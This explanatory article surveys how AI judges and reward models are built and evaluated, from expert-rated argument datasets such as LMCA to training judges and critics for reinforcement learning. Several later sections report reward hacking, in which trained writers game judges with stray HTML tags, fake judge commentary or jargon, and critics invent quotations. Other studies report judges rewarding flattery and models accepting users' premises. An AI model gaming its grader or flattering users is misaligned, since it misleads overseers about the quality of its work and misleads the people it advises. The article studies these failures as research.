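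Optimising against a grader makes the errors it misses more harmful. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) suggests that when a model keeps revising a proof in response to a grader, it can produce a flawed proof that the grader accepts, much as in reward hacking. Reinforcement learning applies similar pressure across thousands of problems.

Using a different model as the grader should help, but different models can miss the same error. Nie and colleagues report that their system found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Human readers and twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it. The system also found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had overlooked in all eleven OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed these mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held after correction.

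DeepSeek's procedure sends experts only the proofs on which the automatic checks are inconclusive, so an error that every check misses never reaches an expert. Developers who use automatic labels should therefore have experts also read a random sample of the proofs that every check approved. DeepSeek's competition results are a small test of this kind. Every solution that the experts marked as fully correct had passed all 64 gradings, and on the unsolved problems the proof-writing model had usually identified the real faults in its own proof. These results are encouraging, but the three competitions had only 24 problems in total.

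## Collecting human ratings of informal arguments

Two experts judging whether a proof is correct agree about nine times in ten. People who rate informal arguments agree much less often, so the labels depend heavily on who the raters are and which question they answer. Some researchers have collected quick judgments from thousands of paid online crowd workers, while others have had a few specialists spend several minutes on each argument.

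### What crowd workers rated

For UKPConvArg1 (2016), by Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych, crowd workers saw two arguments for the same claim and chose the more convincing one. The dataset has 16,000 items, each judged by five workers from a pool of about 3,900, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of 103 datasets. A follow-up, UKPConvArg2, covers the reasons behind such choices, with 70,000 items and 776 workers.

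IBM-ArgQ-30k (2020), by Shai Gretz and colleagues, came out of Project Debater, IBM's effort to build a system that could debate people. It gives each argument a single quality score based on crowd workers' judgments. Cooper and colleagues object that the arguments in IBM's datasets are only one or two sentences long, so they contain little reasoning to assess.

Webis-ArgQuality-20 (2020), by Gienapp and colleagues, has 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics and 13,952 comparisons between those arguments. Workers chose the better argument separately for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) notes that only one worker judged each pair, so nobody can calculate how often two workers would have agreed. The only quality control it describes is a requirement that each worker had at least 95% of their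 earlier tasks approved.

### From choices to scores

Choosing between two arguments is easier than placing one on a scale, and people do it more consistently. To turn the choices into scores, researchers can use the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that developers use to train reward models on preference data. Each argument has a positive strength $\gamma$, and the chance that raters prefer argument $i$ to argument $j$ is

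$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

Setting $\gamma = e^r$ gives the version with reward scores $r$. A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose workers compare three arguments for school uniforms, A, B and C. They prefer A to B in 20 of 30 comparisons and B to C in 20 of 30, and nobody compares A with C. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) are both two thirds. The model then predicts that A would beat C in 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of comparisons.

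Filling in missing comparisons saves a lot of work. An average topic in Webis-ArgQuality-20 has about 64 arguments, so each argument could be compared with about 63 others, but it appears in only about 22 comparisons. Workers could also declare a tie. The basic formula doesn't allow for ties, so Ocampo and colleagues count each one as one win for each argument.

A single strength per argument cannot represent every pattern of choices. If workers also compared A with C and preferred C in 20 of 30 cases, their preferences would form a circle. The best fit would give all three arguments equal strengths and predict an even split for every pair, although each pair had a clear favourite. Such circles can arise when raters use different criteria for different pairs, such as evidence for one and clear writing for another.

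### Logic and persuasion in the same label

Suppose two people want a town to close its swimming pool. One argues that repairs cost more than the pool earns and that the next town's pool has room for everyone. The other describes a child who nearly drowned there last summer. The first gives better reasons, but many people would find the second more convincing. If raters prefer the second, training on their choices rewards a model for favouring a moving story over relevant evidence.

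The three questions in Webis-ArgQuality-20 are meant to measure these qualities separately. Logical quality depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Rhetorical quality is how well the argument persuades an audience, including through emotional appeal and the speaker's credibility. Dialectical quality is how much the argument helps to resolve a disagreement, for example by answering objections. When workers are asked which argument is "more convincing", each worker has to decide how much these qualities count.

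Ratings of an argument also depend on its audience. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies which suggest that an audience's personalities and political and religious views often affect persuasion more than an argument's wording does. Length also helps predict ratings, and at least one dataset controls for it.

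A worker who likes an argument may favour it on every question, so asking separate questions doesn't guarantee independent answers. Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 open models on Webis-ArgQuality-20, and the best, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, reached a kappa of 0.493 with the workers' choices. Some of the remaining disagreement presumably comes from the model's errors and some from the workers', but with only one worker per pair, the dataset gives no way to separate them.

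### Keeping individual ratings

When several people rate the same argument, developers usually average their ratings or take the majority view, which discards information about how much the raters disagree. For example, the average is 0.5 when ten people all find an argument mediocre and give it 0.5, but also when five give it 0 and five give it 1, perhaps because they read a premise differently.

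*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* argues for publishing each person's ratings. It compares three groups who rated the same 304 debate arguments: experts, students and crowd workers. Agreement on overall quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.443 among the experts, 0.233 among the students and 0.140 among the crowd workers. Pooling experts with students lowered agreement to 0.126. Even the experts' agreement is low, given that they developed the rating scheme themselves.

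The review then reports how well a model that perfectly predicted one group's average ratings would predict another group's. Experts' ratings of overall quality followed the same general trend as crowd workers', but predictions of students' ratings from either group's were effectively random. A model may therefore score low on such a dataset only because it learned from a different group's ratings.

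Some disagreement is error, and the review acknowledges that individual ratings don't show which differences are mistakes and which are reasonable. Short written reasons would help distinguish them. Individual ratings are still worth keeping, because a developer can average them later but cannot recover them from an average. Only 24 of the 103 datasets include individual ratings, and 45 give no information about the raters' backgrounds.

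### Rating a critique instead of a conclusion

Cooper and colleagues built LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of critiques rated by experts. It covers contested questions, which they call conceptual, in ethics, the philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and the risks of advanced AI.

Their premise is that an argument about such a question is easier to rate than the answer, especially when raters see the argument alongside the position it attacks. They admit that this is hard to justify in theory. As evidence, they observe that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but opponents often agree on which arguments are important, so philosophy textbooks concentrate on teaching arguments.

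The version described in their paper has 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. The positions come from books, blogs, students' coursework, language models and other sources. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which presents a combined score for models based partly on LMCA.

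Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | how much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | how precisely a careful reader can tell what it means |
| Dead weight | how much of the text adds nothing to the argument |
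| Single issue | whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | how good it is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength have a numerical meaning. Suppose a position is that Z follows from either X or Y, and that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely. Z is then 75% likely. If X were false, the probability of Z would fall by a third, to 50%, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique makes X half as likely as before, its strength is 0.5. The product, 1/6, is the share of the position that the critique refutes. Calculating the probability of Z directly gives the same result, since it falls by a sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

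To set the overall score, raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. Good writing might raise a middling critique's score from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation surrounded by confused and mistaken text might get only 0.5.

Several rules keep persuasion out of the strength score. Saying that most philosophers reject dualism gets no credit as an objection to dualism, because only arguments about the subject itself count. A general complaint that the position fails to justify its claims also gets no credit. Adding a bad argument to a good critique lowers its correctness but should not change the product of strength and centrality. If the position has two equally plausible readings, a critique that refutes only one gets a very low score.

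### Choosing critiques and rating them

Many bad critiques are easy to recognise, so researchers would learn little about a judge (a model that rates arguments) by adding more of them. Cooper and colleagues therefore had language models write many critiques and had their best model judges rate them all. They kept critiques on which the judges disagreed, along with some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. People made the final selection. Like PRM800K's selection of convincing wrong solutions, this method directs experts' time to cases that models find hard. It may also make the dataset harder for the models that helped select it than for other models of similar ability.

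A rating takes 5 to 15 minutes on average when the texts are short. At that rate, the paper's 1,458 ratings would take about 120 to 365 hours, and longer texts would take more time.

Each person first rates a critique without seeing anyone else's scores. Its source is also hidden, though it was visible for some early ratings. When two people's scores differ widely, they discuss why. Someone who overlooked a point, such as another possible reading of the position, can add a new rating with an explanation. The original rating stays in the dataset.

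### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in LMCA claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. In paraphrase:

> Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
> Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
> Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. Critique 1 objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks that nobody has moral obligations could accept the premise without contradiction.

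Critique 3 is that the second premise contains the "ought". If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. That is a moral claim, so the premises are not purely factual.

Three experts rated both critiques. They gave Critique 3 overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1, and Critique 1 scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave Critique 1 an overall score of 0.9 and praised it for finding a hidden "ought". These are its scores beside those of Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater:

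| | Cooper | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 |

The paper combines such differences into a weighted loss, where 0 means perfect agreement. With $\Delta$ for the absolute difference between the human's score and the model's, the loss is

$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality} \times \text{strength}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

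For Critique 1, the overall scores differ by 0.9, which contributes 0.45. The products of centrality and strength are 0 and 0.9, which adds 0.18, and correctness adds 0.10. The total is 0.73. Using the other two experts' ratings would give 0.71 and about 0.69, so the choice of expert hardly matters here. When the human's clarity score is below 0.5, the loss uses only clarity and the overall score, because the other ratings mean little if the rater couldn't understand the critique.

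The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often can't say whether a critique is central but weak or strong but peripheral, and the product should be low either way. Suppose someone objects that approval voting violates an "essential" rule, and the rule turns out to be unimportant. The critique is central but weak if its target is the claim that approval voting is a good system, and strong but peripheral if its target is the claim that approval voting satisfies the rule.

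The paper's other measure tests only whether a model orders critiques of the same position correctly. If a model ranks two critiques the wrong way round, its loss is the difference between the human's overall scores, so confusing a 0.45 with a 0.43 gives a loss of only 0.02. If the model ties them, the loss is half the difference. This measure is unaffected by a model's tendency to give high or low scores overall, but it can miss a serious mistake. For example, a model that gave Critique 1 a score of 0.9 and Critique 3 a score of 0.95 would have no loss, because the order is right.

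The current LMCA score has a similar weakness. Epoch AI explains that it is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Adding 0.2 to all of the model's ratings would therefore leave the score unchanged. The score is suitable for comparing models, but a developer who wants a judge to reject bad arguments also needs to know whether a 0.9 from the judge indicates the same quality as a 0.9 from an expert.

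### Agreement before and after discussion

Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 critiques, and his ratings had an average loss of 0.139 against her first ratings. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model in the paper, had a loss of 0.208 on the same comparison. Two other raters' scores were also closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were.

For a more careful test, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings, plus some time in writing, discussing their differences. The instructions were to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, and not because others disagreed. These are the average losses against the group's average final rating:

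| Ratings | Loss |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the rater |
| After discussion | 0.058 to 0.069, depending on the rater |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison favours the human raters, because the final average includes their own ratings and reflects a discussion that GPT-5 did not take part in. Cooper's results suggest that rechecking ratings could improve them with less effort. Her first ratings had a loss of 0.123 against the final average. Before any discussion, she rechecked most of them while able to see the best model judges' ratings, and the loss fell to 0.077. She felt that the models' ratings had helped little compared with looking again.

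Most large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different views about how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion usually reduced the gap between any two raters to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed about the critique's strength, as expected from the dataset's premise.

Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

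Another case depended on an intuition. The position was that lacking money doesn't make people unfree, because only active interference by others can. The critique was that if one person is born without legs and another has their legs removed at birth by their government, it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk, since both live with the same constraint. The four overall ratings were 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The raters tried to consider what other people would find intuitive, but Cooper and colleagues accept that their own intuitions influenced the scores.

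The last dispute was over a proposal that the state make every district match the country's ethnic mix, moving households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts choice, so they may have already taken the objection into account. The overall ratings range from 0.13 to 0.70.

Rating arguments reduces the influence of contested conclusions but doesn't remove it. If a position depends entirely on the existence of God and a critique denies it, the rater has to take a view on whether God exists.

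### Whose standard the ratings represent

By August 2026, Cooper had rated all but 16 of LMCA's 1,461 arguments, so any peculiarity in her judgment affects nearly the whole dataset. Because there are only 2,140 ratings in total, more than half of the arguments have no second rating that could reveal it.

The other raters are a small group of her colleagues and collaborators, who have worked together on the same questions and so are likely to share assumptions about which intuitions count and which objections are obvious. Cooper and colleagues say that different raters might have produced different results. They estimate that noise in the human ratings would limit even the best possible judge to a score of about 85 rather than 100 on the current measure. They base that estimate on agreement within this group, so a judge that scored 85 would have matched the group's standard, which philosophers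 with other training might not share.

A judge could also score well by recognising from the style who wrote a critique, without following the argument, because critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. This problem becomes more serious if developers use the ratings for training, a possibility that *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* explores. The human raters could often guess the author too, even with the source hidden, so their ratings may be somewhat biased against machine-written text.

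Matched pairs would make style a less useful cue to a critique's quality. A researcher could rewrite a strong human critique to introduce a mistake while keeping its style, or have a model rewrite it in a different style without changing the argument. LMCA has several critiques for many positions, but few positions have a good spread of strong and weak ones.

### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected ratings for choosing between two AI safety research proposals, a task closer to an everyday research decision. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence.

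Four researchers worked on each question. They first scored its three proposals individually, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Each researcher was scheduled to spend half an hour per question, for a total of about 90 hours of expert time across all researchers for the whole dataset.

Baig and colleagues measured label quality by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This is a stricter test than LMCA's comparison of final ratings, because people who have discussed a proposal may have persuaded each other. Preferences agreed 53% of the time before discussion, about the rate expected by chance, and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only among labels that researchers gave with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. With 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, that rise could be chance.

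Recordings of the discussions help explain the low agreement. In 17% of disagreements, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one was unaware of earlier research. Careful reading and better information could fix these. But 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. Another half-hour of discussion would probably not settle those disagreements.

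For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, since one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs. Based on scores from the other discussion pair, they estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of the labels. A more common measure, which requires the same person to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. Neither figure applies to ordinary proposals, because Baig and colleagues filtered for clear cases.

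The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, and every other model scored within that range. Those models include Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues describe as at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. Doing well on such tests therefore doesn't guarantee good judgment of research proposals.

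Part of the difficulty is that models and researchers can apply different criteria. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although researchers were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. A judge that consistently applies a different standard can therefore score below chance, even if it reasons well under that standard.

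The comparison with people also needs care because the human labels came from researchers who had talked to a colleague, while the models judged alone. The human figure of 77% therefore doesn't show how well a single researcher would do on first reading.

Models do much better at some other research decisions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well they choose and interpret experiments on eight AI research problems, where each experiment returns results and the final work gets a score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing power needed to reach the same score. TasteVal tests a different skill, however, and the results in its tasks soon reveal a poor choice, whereas a researcher choosing between two proposals on paper has no such results to learn from.

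## Training a judge on the ratings and using it as a reward

Reinforcement learning can require scores for 100,000 texts, far more than experts can rate by hand. A developer can instead train a judge to predict the experts' ratings and use its predictions as the reward. In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reported on the first step, training the judge, using ratings from LMCA, the dataset of expert-rated critiques.

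The judge is Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It reads a position and a critique and answers with one digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers calculate the rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. If 7 has a probability of 60% and 8 has 40%, the rating is 7.4.

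This method gives the same rating on every run. When a model writes out its reasoning before rating, its ratings vary between runs, so developers have to average several. The method also suits the data because LMCA's raters seldom wrote down their reasons, so a model has little expert reasoning to imitate.

When the untrained Qwen model answered with a single digit instead of reasoning in writing first, its error rose only slightly, from 0.0997 to 0.1082. This is the error on LMCA's ranking measure, which penalises putting critiques in the wrong order. (Reversing one pair in five when the scores differ by 0.55 would give an error of 0.11.) Skipping the reasoning raised the error more for Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from 0.0501 to 0.0651.

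### Why the average is a poor target

Training the judge by penalising the distance between its average and the expert's rating can leave it with the wrong probabilities, because very different sets of probabilities can have the same average. Suppose the expert's rating corresponds to a 4. A judge that gives 46% each to 0 and 8, and 1% to every other digit, has an average of about 4, so its penalty is almost zero. Yet those probabilities mean that the critique is almost certainly either worthless or excellent, when the expert found it middling.

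The researchers therefore trained the model towards a full set of probabilities in the shape of a bell curve around the expert's rating $y$. The target for digit $d$ is

$$t_d \propto e^{-(d-y)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve, and the loss is $-\sum_d t_d \ln p_d$, where $p_d$ is the model's probability for that digit. With a width of 1 and a rating of 4, the target gives 40% to 4, 24% each to 3 and 5, and 5% each to 2 and 6. A model that matches this has a loss of about 1.4, while the model that splits its bets between 0 and 8 has a loss of 4.6. The curve also makes near misses cheap, which is reasonable when the experts are unsure of their own ratings.

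The researchers divided the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways. After three epochs (passes through the training set), the judge had improved on all five. It had closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one of the five splits, they also trained a judge for twelve epochs:

| Ranking error on the test set | Before training | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
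|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The twelve-epoch judge learned from 262 critiques, compared with 343 for the three-epoch one, because the researchers set some aside to monitor training. At LMCA's usual 5 to 15 minutes per rating for short texts, an expert needs about 22 to 66 hours to give 262 ratings. That is very little time for halving the error, although nobody has repeated the longer training on the other splits.

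### What the judge may have learned

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model scored 29% of these at 0.9 or higher, as well as 10% of the 42 human-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. After training, it scored none in either group that high.

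Fluent, confident prose may have misled the untrained model. But LMCA's selection process favoured machine-written critiques that fooled other judges, so these 58 are probably harder to recognise as bad than ordinary bad critiques. A judge could also have improved just as much by learning to mark down anything that sounds machine-written.

To test this, the researchers had the critiques reworded, and the trained judge kept its advantage. The results in Mandarin were less clear, since the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. The researchers suspect that training stopped too early, because the twelve-epoch judge did much better in Mandarin. However, the split they tested it on was not one of the two where training had hurt.

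The rewording test makes it unlikely that the judge had simply memorised phrases, but it doesn't rule out cues that survive rewording, such as the topic, the number of points, or whether the critique gives an example. Before any training, the model gave high scores to junk, and its ratings barely changed under rewording then either, so a stable rating is little evidence that a judge has followed the argument.

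### Optimising a writer against a judge

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* proposes, as the next step, using the judge's scores as the reward for a model that writes critiques, but it doesn't try this. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge.

The trained judge overrated none of the 100 bad critiques in the test set, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a group of eight bad critiques would include at least one overrated critique 22% of the time. GRPO would give that critique the largest advantage in its group, and the writer would learn to produce more like it.

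Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety. Each judge was based on the same model as the writer it scored, and a much stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert. The expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps while the judge's scores kept rising. Even at the best checkpoint, the stories had achieved only 8% of the improvement possible by training on the expert's own scores, and the experiment plans 39%.

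Their remedy is to keep updating the judge. Training pauses while the expert critiques the writer's latest texts and the judge learns from those critiques, then resumes. With judges fine-tuned this way, the story writer made about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert ratings than direct training, and the experiment planner made all of it with 10 times fewer.

The judges trained only on scores were much less robust than those trained on the expert's full written critiques. The LMCA judge also learned from scores alone, so it may not be robust enough to use as a reward.

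Collecting enough ratings would also take a lot of expert time. For the stories, Ye and Benton's method that used the fewest expert ratings put the expert's advice into a written rubric. It used about 3,000 ratings and achieved 35% of the possible improvement. At LMCA's pace, 3,000 ratings would take 250 to 750 hours. Human experts also disagree more than repeated runs of one model do, so the same number of human ratings might produce less improvement.

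A model trained against a judge can learn to raise its scores with tricks unrelated to the quality of its answers. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge that could see the correct answers scored a model's answers to school mathematics problems. The model learned to add excess brackets and HTML tags, and its scores rose sharply even though its accuracy had peaked early. Penalties that restrain the training reduced the problem.

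Other ways of gaming a judge look more like good work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote a model's instructions to raise a judge's ratings. The system found which technical terms raised the ratings and made the model open every explanation with them. The same judge had agreed with people 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set.

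### Rewarding a model's own moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) carried out the whole procedure for moral arguments in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, using Google's small Gemma-4 4B model as both writer and judge. They hoped that learning to argue well would also make the model judge moral questions well.

The 156 dilemmas came from four classic novels. For each, a larger model wrote the situation and two duties as logical formulas, and a solver checked that either duty could be fulfilled but not both. This prevented the writer from settling the dilemma with an easy compromise. The solver cannot determine which duty matters more, so the judge decided that.

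The model wrote eight answers to each dilemma, arguing from an assigned ethical theory such as utilitarianism. It then compared all 28 pairs in both orders, considering their logic, rhetoric and contribution to the discussion. If the winner changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Answers that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, with a deduction for being longer than the others.

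De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the judge on 15,000 pairs from IBM-ArgQ-30k, the collection of short arguments rated by crowd workers. It chose the argument the workers had rated higher 55.0% of the time when their scores were close and 93.3% of the time when the scores were far apart. These figures exclude the third of all pairs on which it gave no consistent verdict. A 31-billion-parameter model was only slightly more accurate (57.1% and 95.0%), but it was inconsistent on far fewer pairs (10.7%).

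High accuracy on clear pairs is reassuring only at the start of training. As a writer improves, its eight answers become more alike, so the judge has to compare more close pairs, where it does little better than chance.

Training changed the model's behaviour on other tests as follows:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
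| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whichever party is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had become more decisive but no better at judging moral questions. Its answers used "must" and "should" far more often, and "because" and "even if" less often. The judge had rewarded "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style the researchers measured.

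De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest route to one, which is to accept whatever premise the user supplies. Imagine someone who asks whether to stop speaking to a selfish sister who refused to lend them money. A decisive answer can argue validly from the premise that the sister is selfish, and a reward for good arguments gives the model little reason to ask whether she is. (The "validity" in the paper's title refers to the quality of the moral judgment, not to logical validity.)

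This explanation is plausible but untested. The study used one small model, trained it once in each set-up, and had no people read the resulting arguments. Still, developers should not treat stable verdicts as a sign of good judgment, because they are easy to produce. With four chosen examples in its prompt, the untrained model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of cases but accepted the user's framing in 29.0%.

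### Flattery, length and jargon

Judges trained on ordinary preference data have similar weaknesses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured these weaknesses by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They tested four trained reward models and three general language models prompted to judge, and compared their judgments with the majority view of three people on 100 pairs per feature.

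The models' choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The trained reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they conflicted with people more than half the time. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate, but the prompted judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Across all the models, the longer version was chosen 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time, though people chose the list nearly as often.

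Small imbalances in the training data may have caused some of this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, human labellers chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. In natural answers, jargon may well accompany expertise, and a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself.

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) put such preferences into words. They trained a model at OpenAI to write rubrics, and rewarded it when a judge following the rubric made the same choices as a reward model. For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary users, the resulting rubric favoured a confident tone and accepting the user's premise, and gave high marks to concrete results even if they contained small inaccuracies. A writer trained on such a reward could easily become as pliable as the one that argued about dilemmas.

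Better training pairs can correct some of these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers that people had rejected, rewrote them to add jargon or another feature, and trained the reward models to prefer the answers people had chosen. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose for flattery and lists, where the models had been no more biased than people before this training. Developers should therefore compare a judge with people before deciding which biases to correct.

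### Giving the judge a critic

A judge that struggles to find a flaw may still be able to check one that somebody else points out. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues showed that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues found the same for computer code. The models also reported flaws that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was harder to criticise.

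Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a model that acts as judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was correct. In one condition the solver defended its answer alone, and in the other a copy of the strong model also said whether it agreed and why. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions:

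| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can check both conditions with little effort before training. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

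The benefit came mainly from rejecting wrong solutions. This is useful for a reward because accepting a bad solution teaches the writer to produce more like it, while wrongly rejecting a good one only withholds some credit.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that a critic can also make a judge harder to exploit by trying many answers. On a set of programming problems, picking the answer the judge scored highest out of up to 20 attempts lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made no reliable difference, but the main experiments used only 28 questions, too few to detect a small effect.

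### Training the writer and the critic together

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

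Without a critic, the writer learned to insert text that looked like the judge's own commentary. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while the reward rose.

In the other version, the same model also played a critic. The critic's reward was $1 - r$, where $r$ was the writer's reward, so the critic gained by exposing errors. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with the answer key as the reward. It also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

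The critic also learned to trick the judge. With no word limit, it won nearly every time by writing long critiques, so the researchers capped them at 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capital letters. Letting the writer reply compensated for much of the judge's weakness. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it was still rewarded only for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong.

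Wells and colleagues had less success with a similar set-up in 2026. Accuracy rose, but so did reward hacking, as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues reply that Wells and colleagues used problems the model could already mostly solve, then weakened the model by restricting its reasoning. This may explain the difference in results, but no experiment has varied only that factor.

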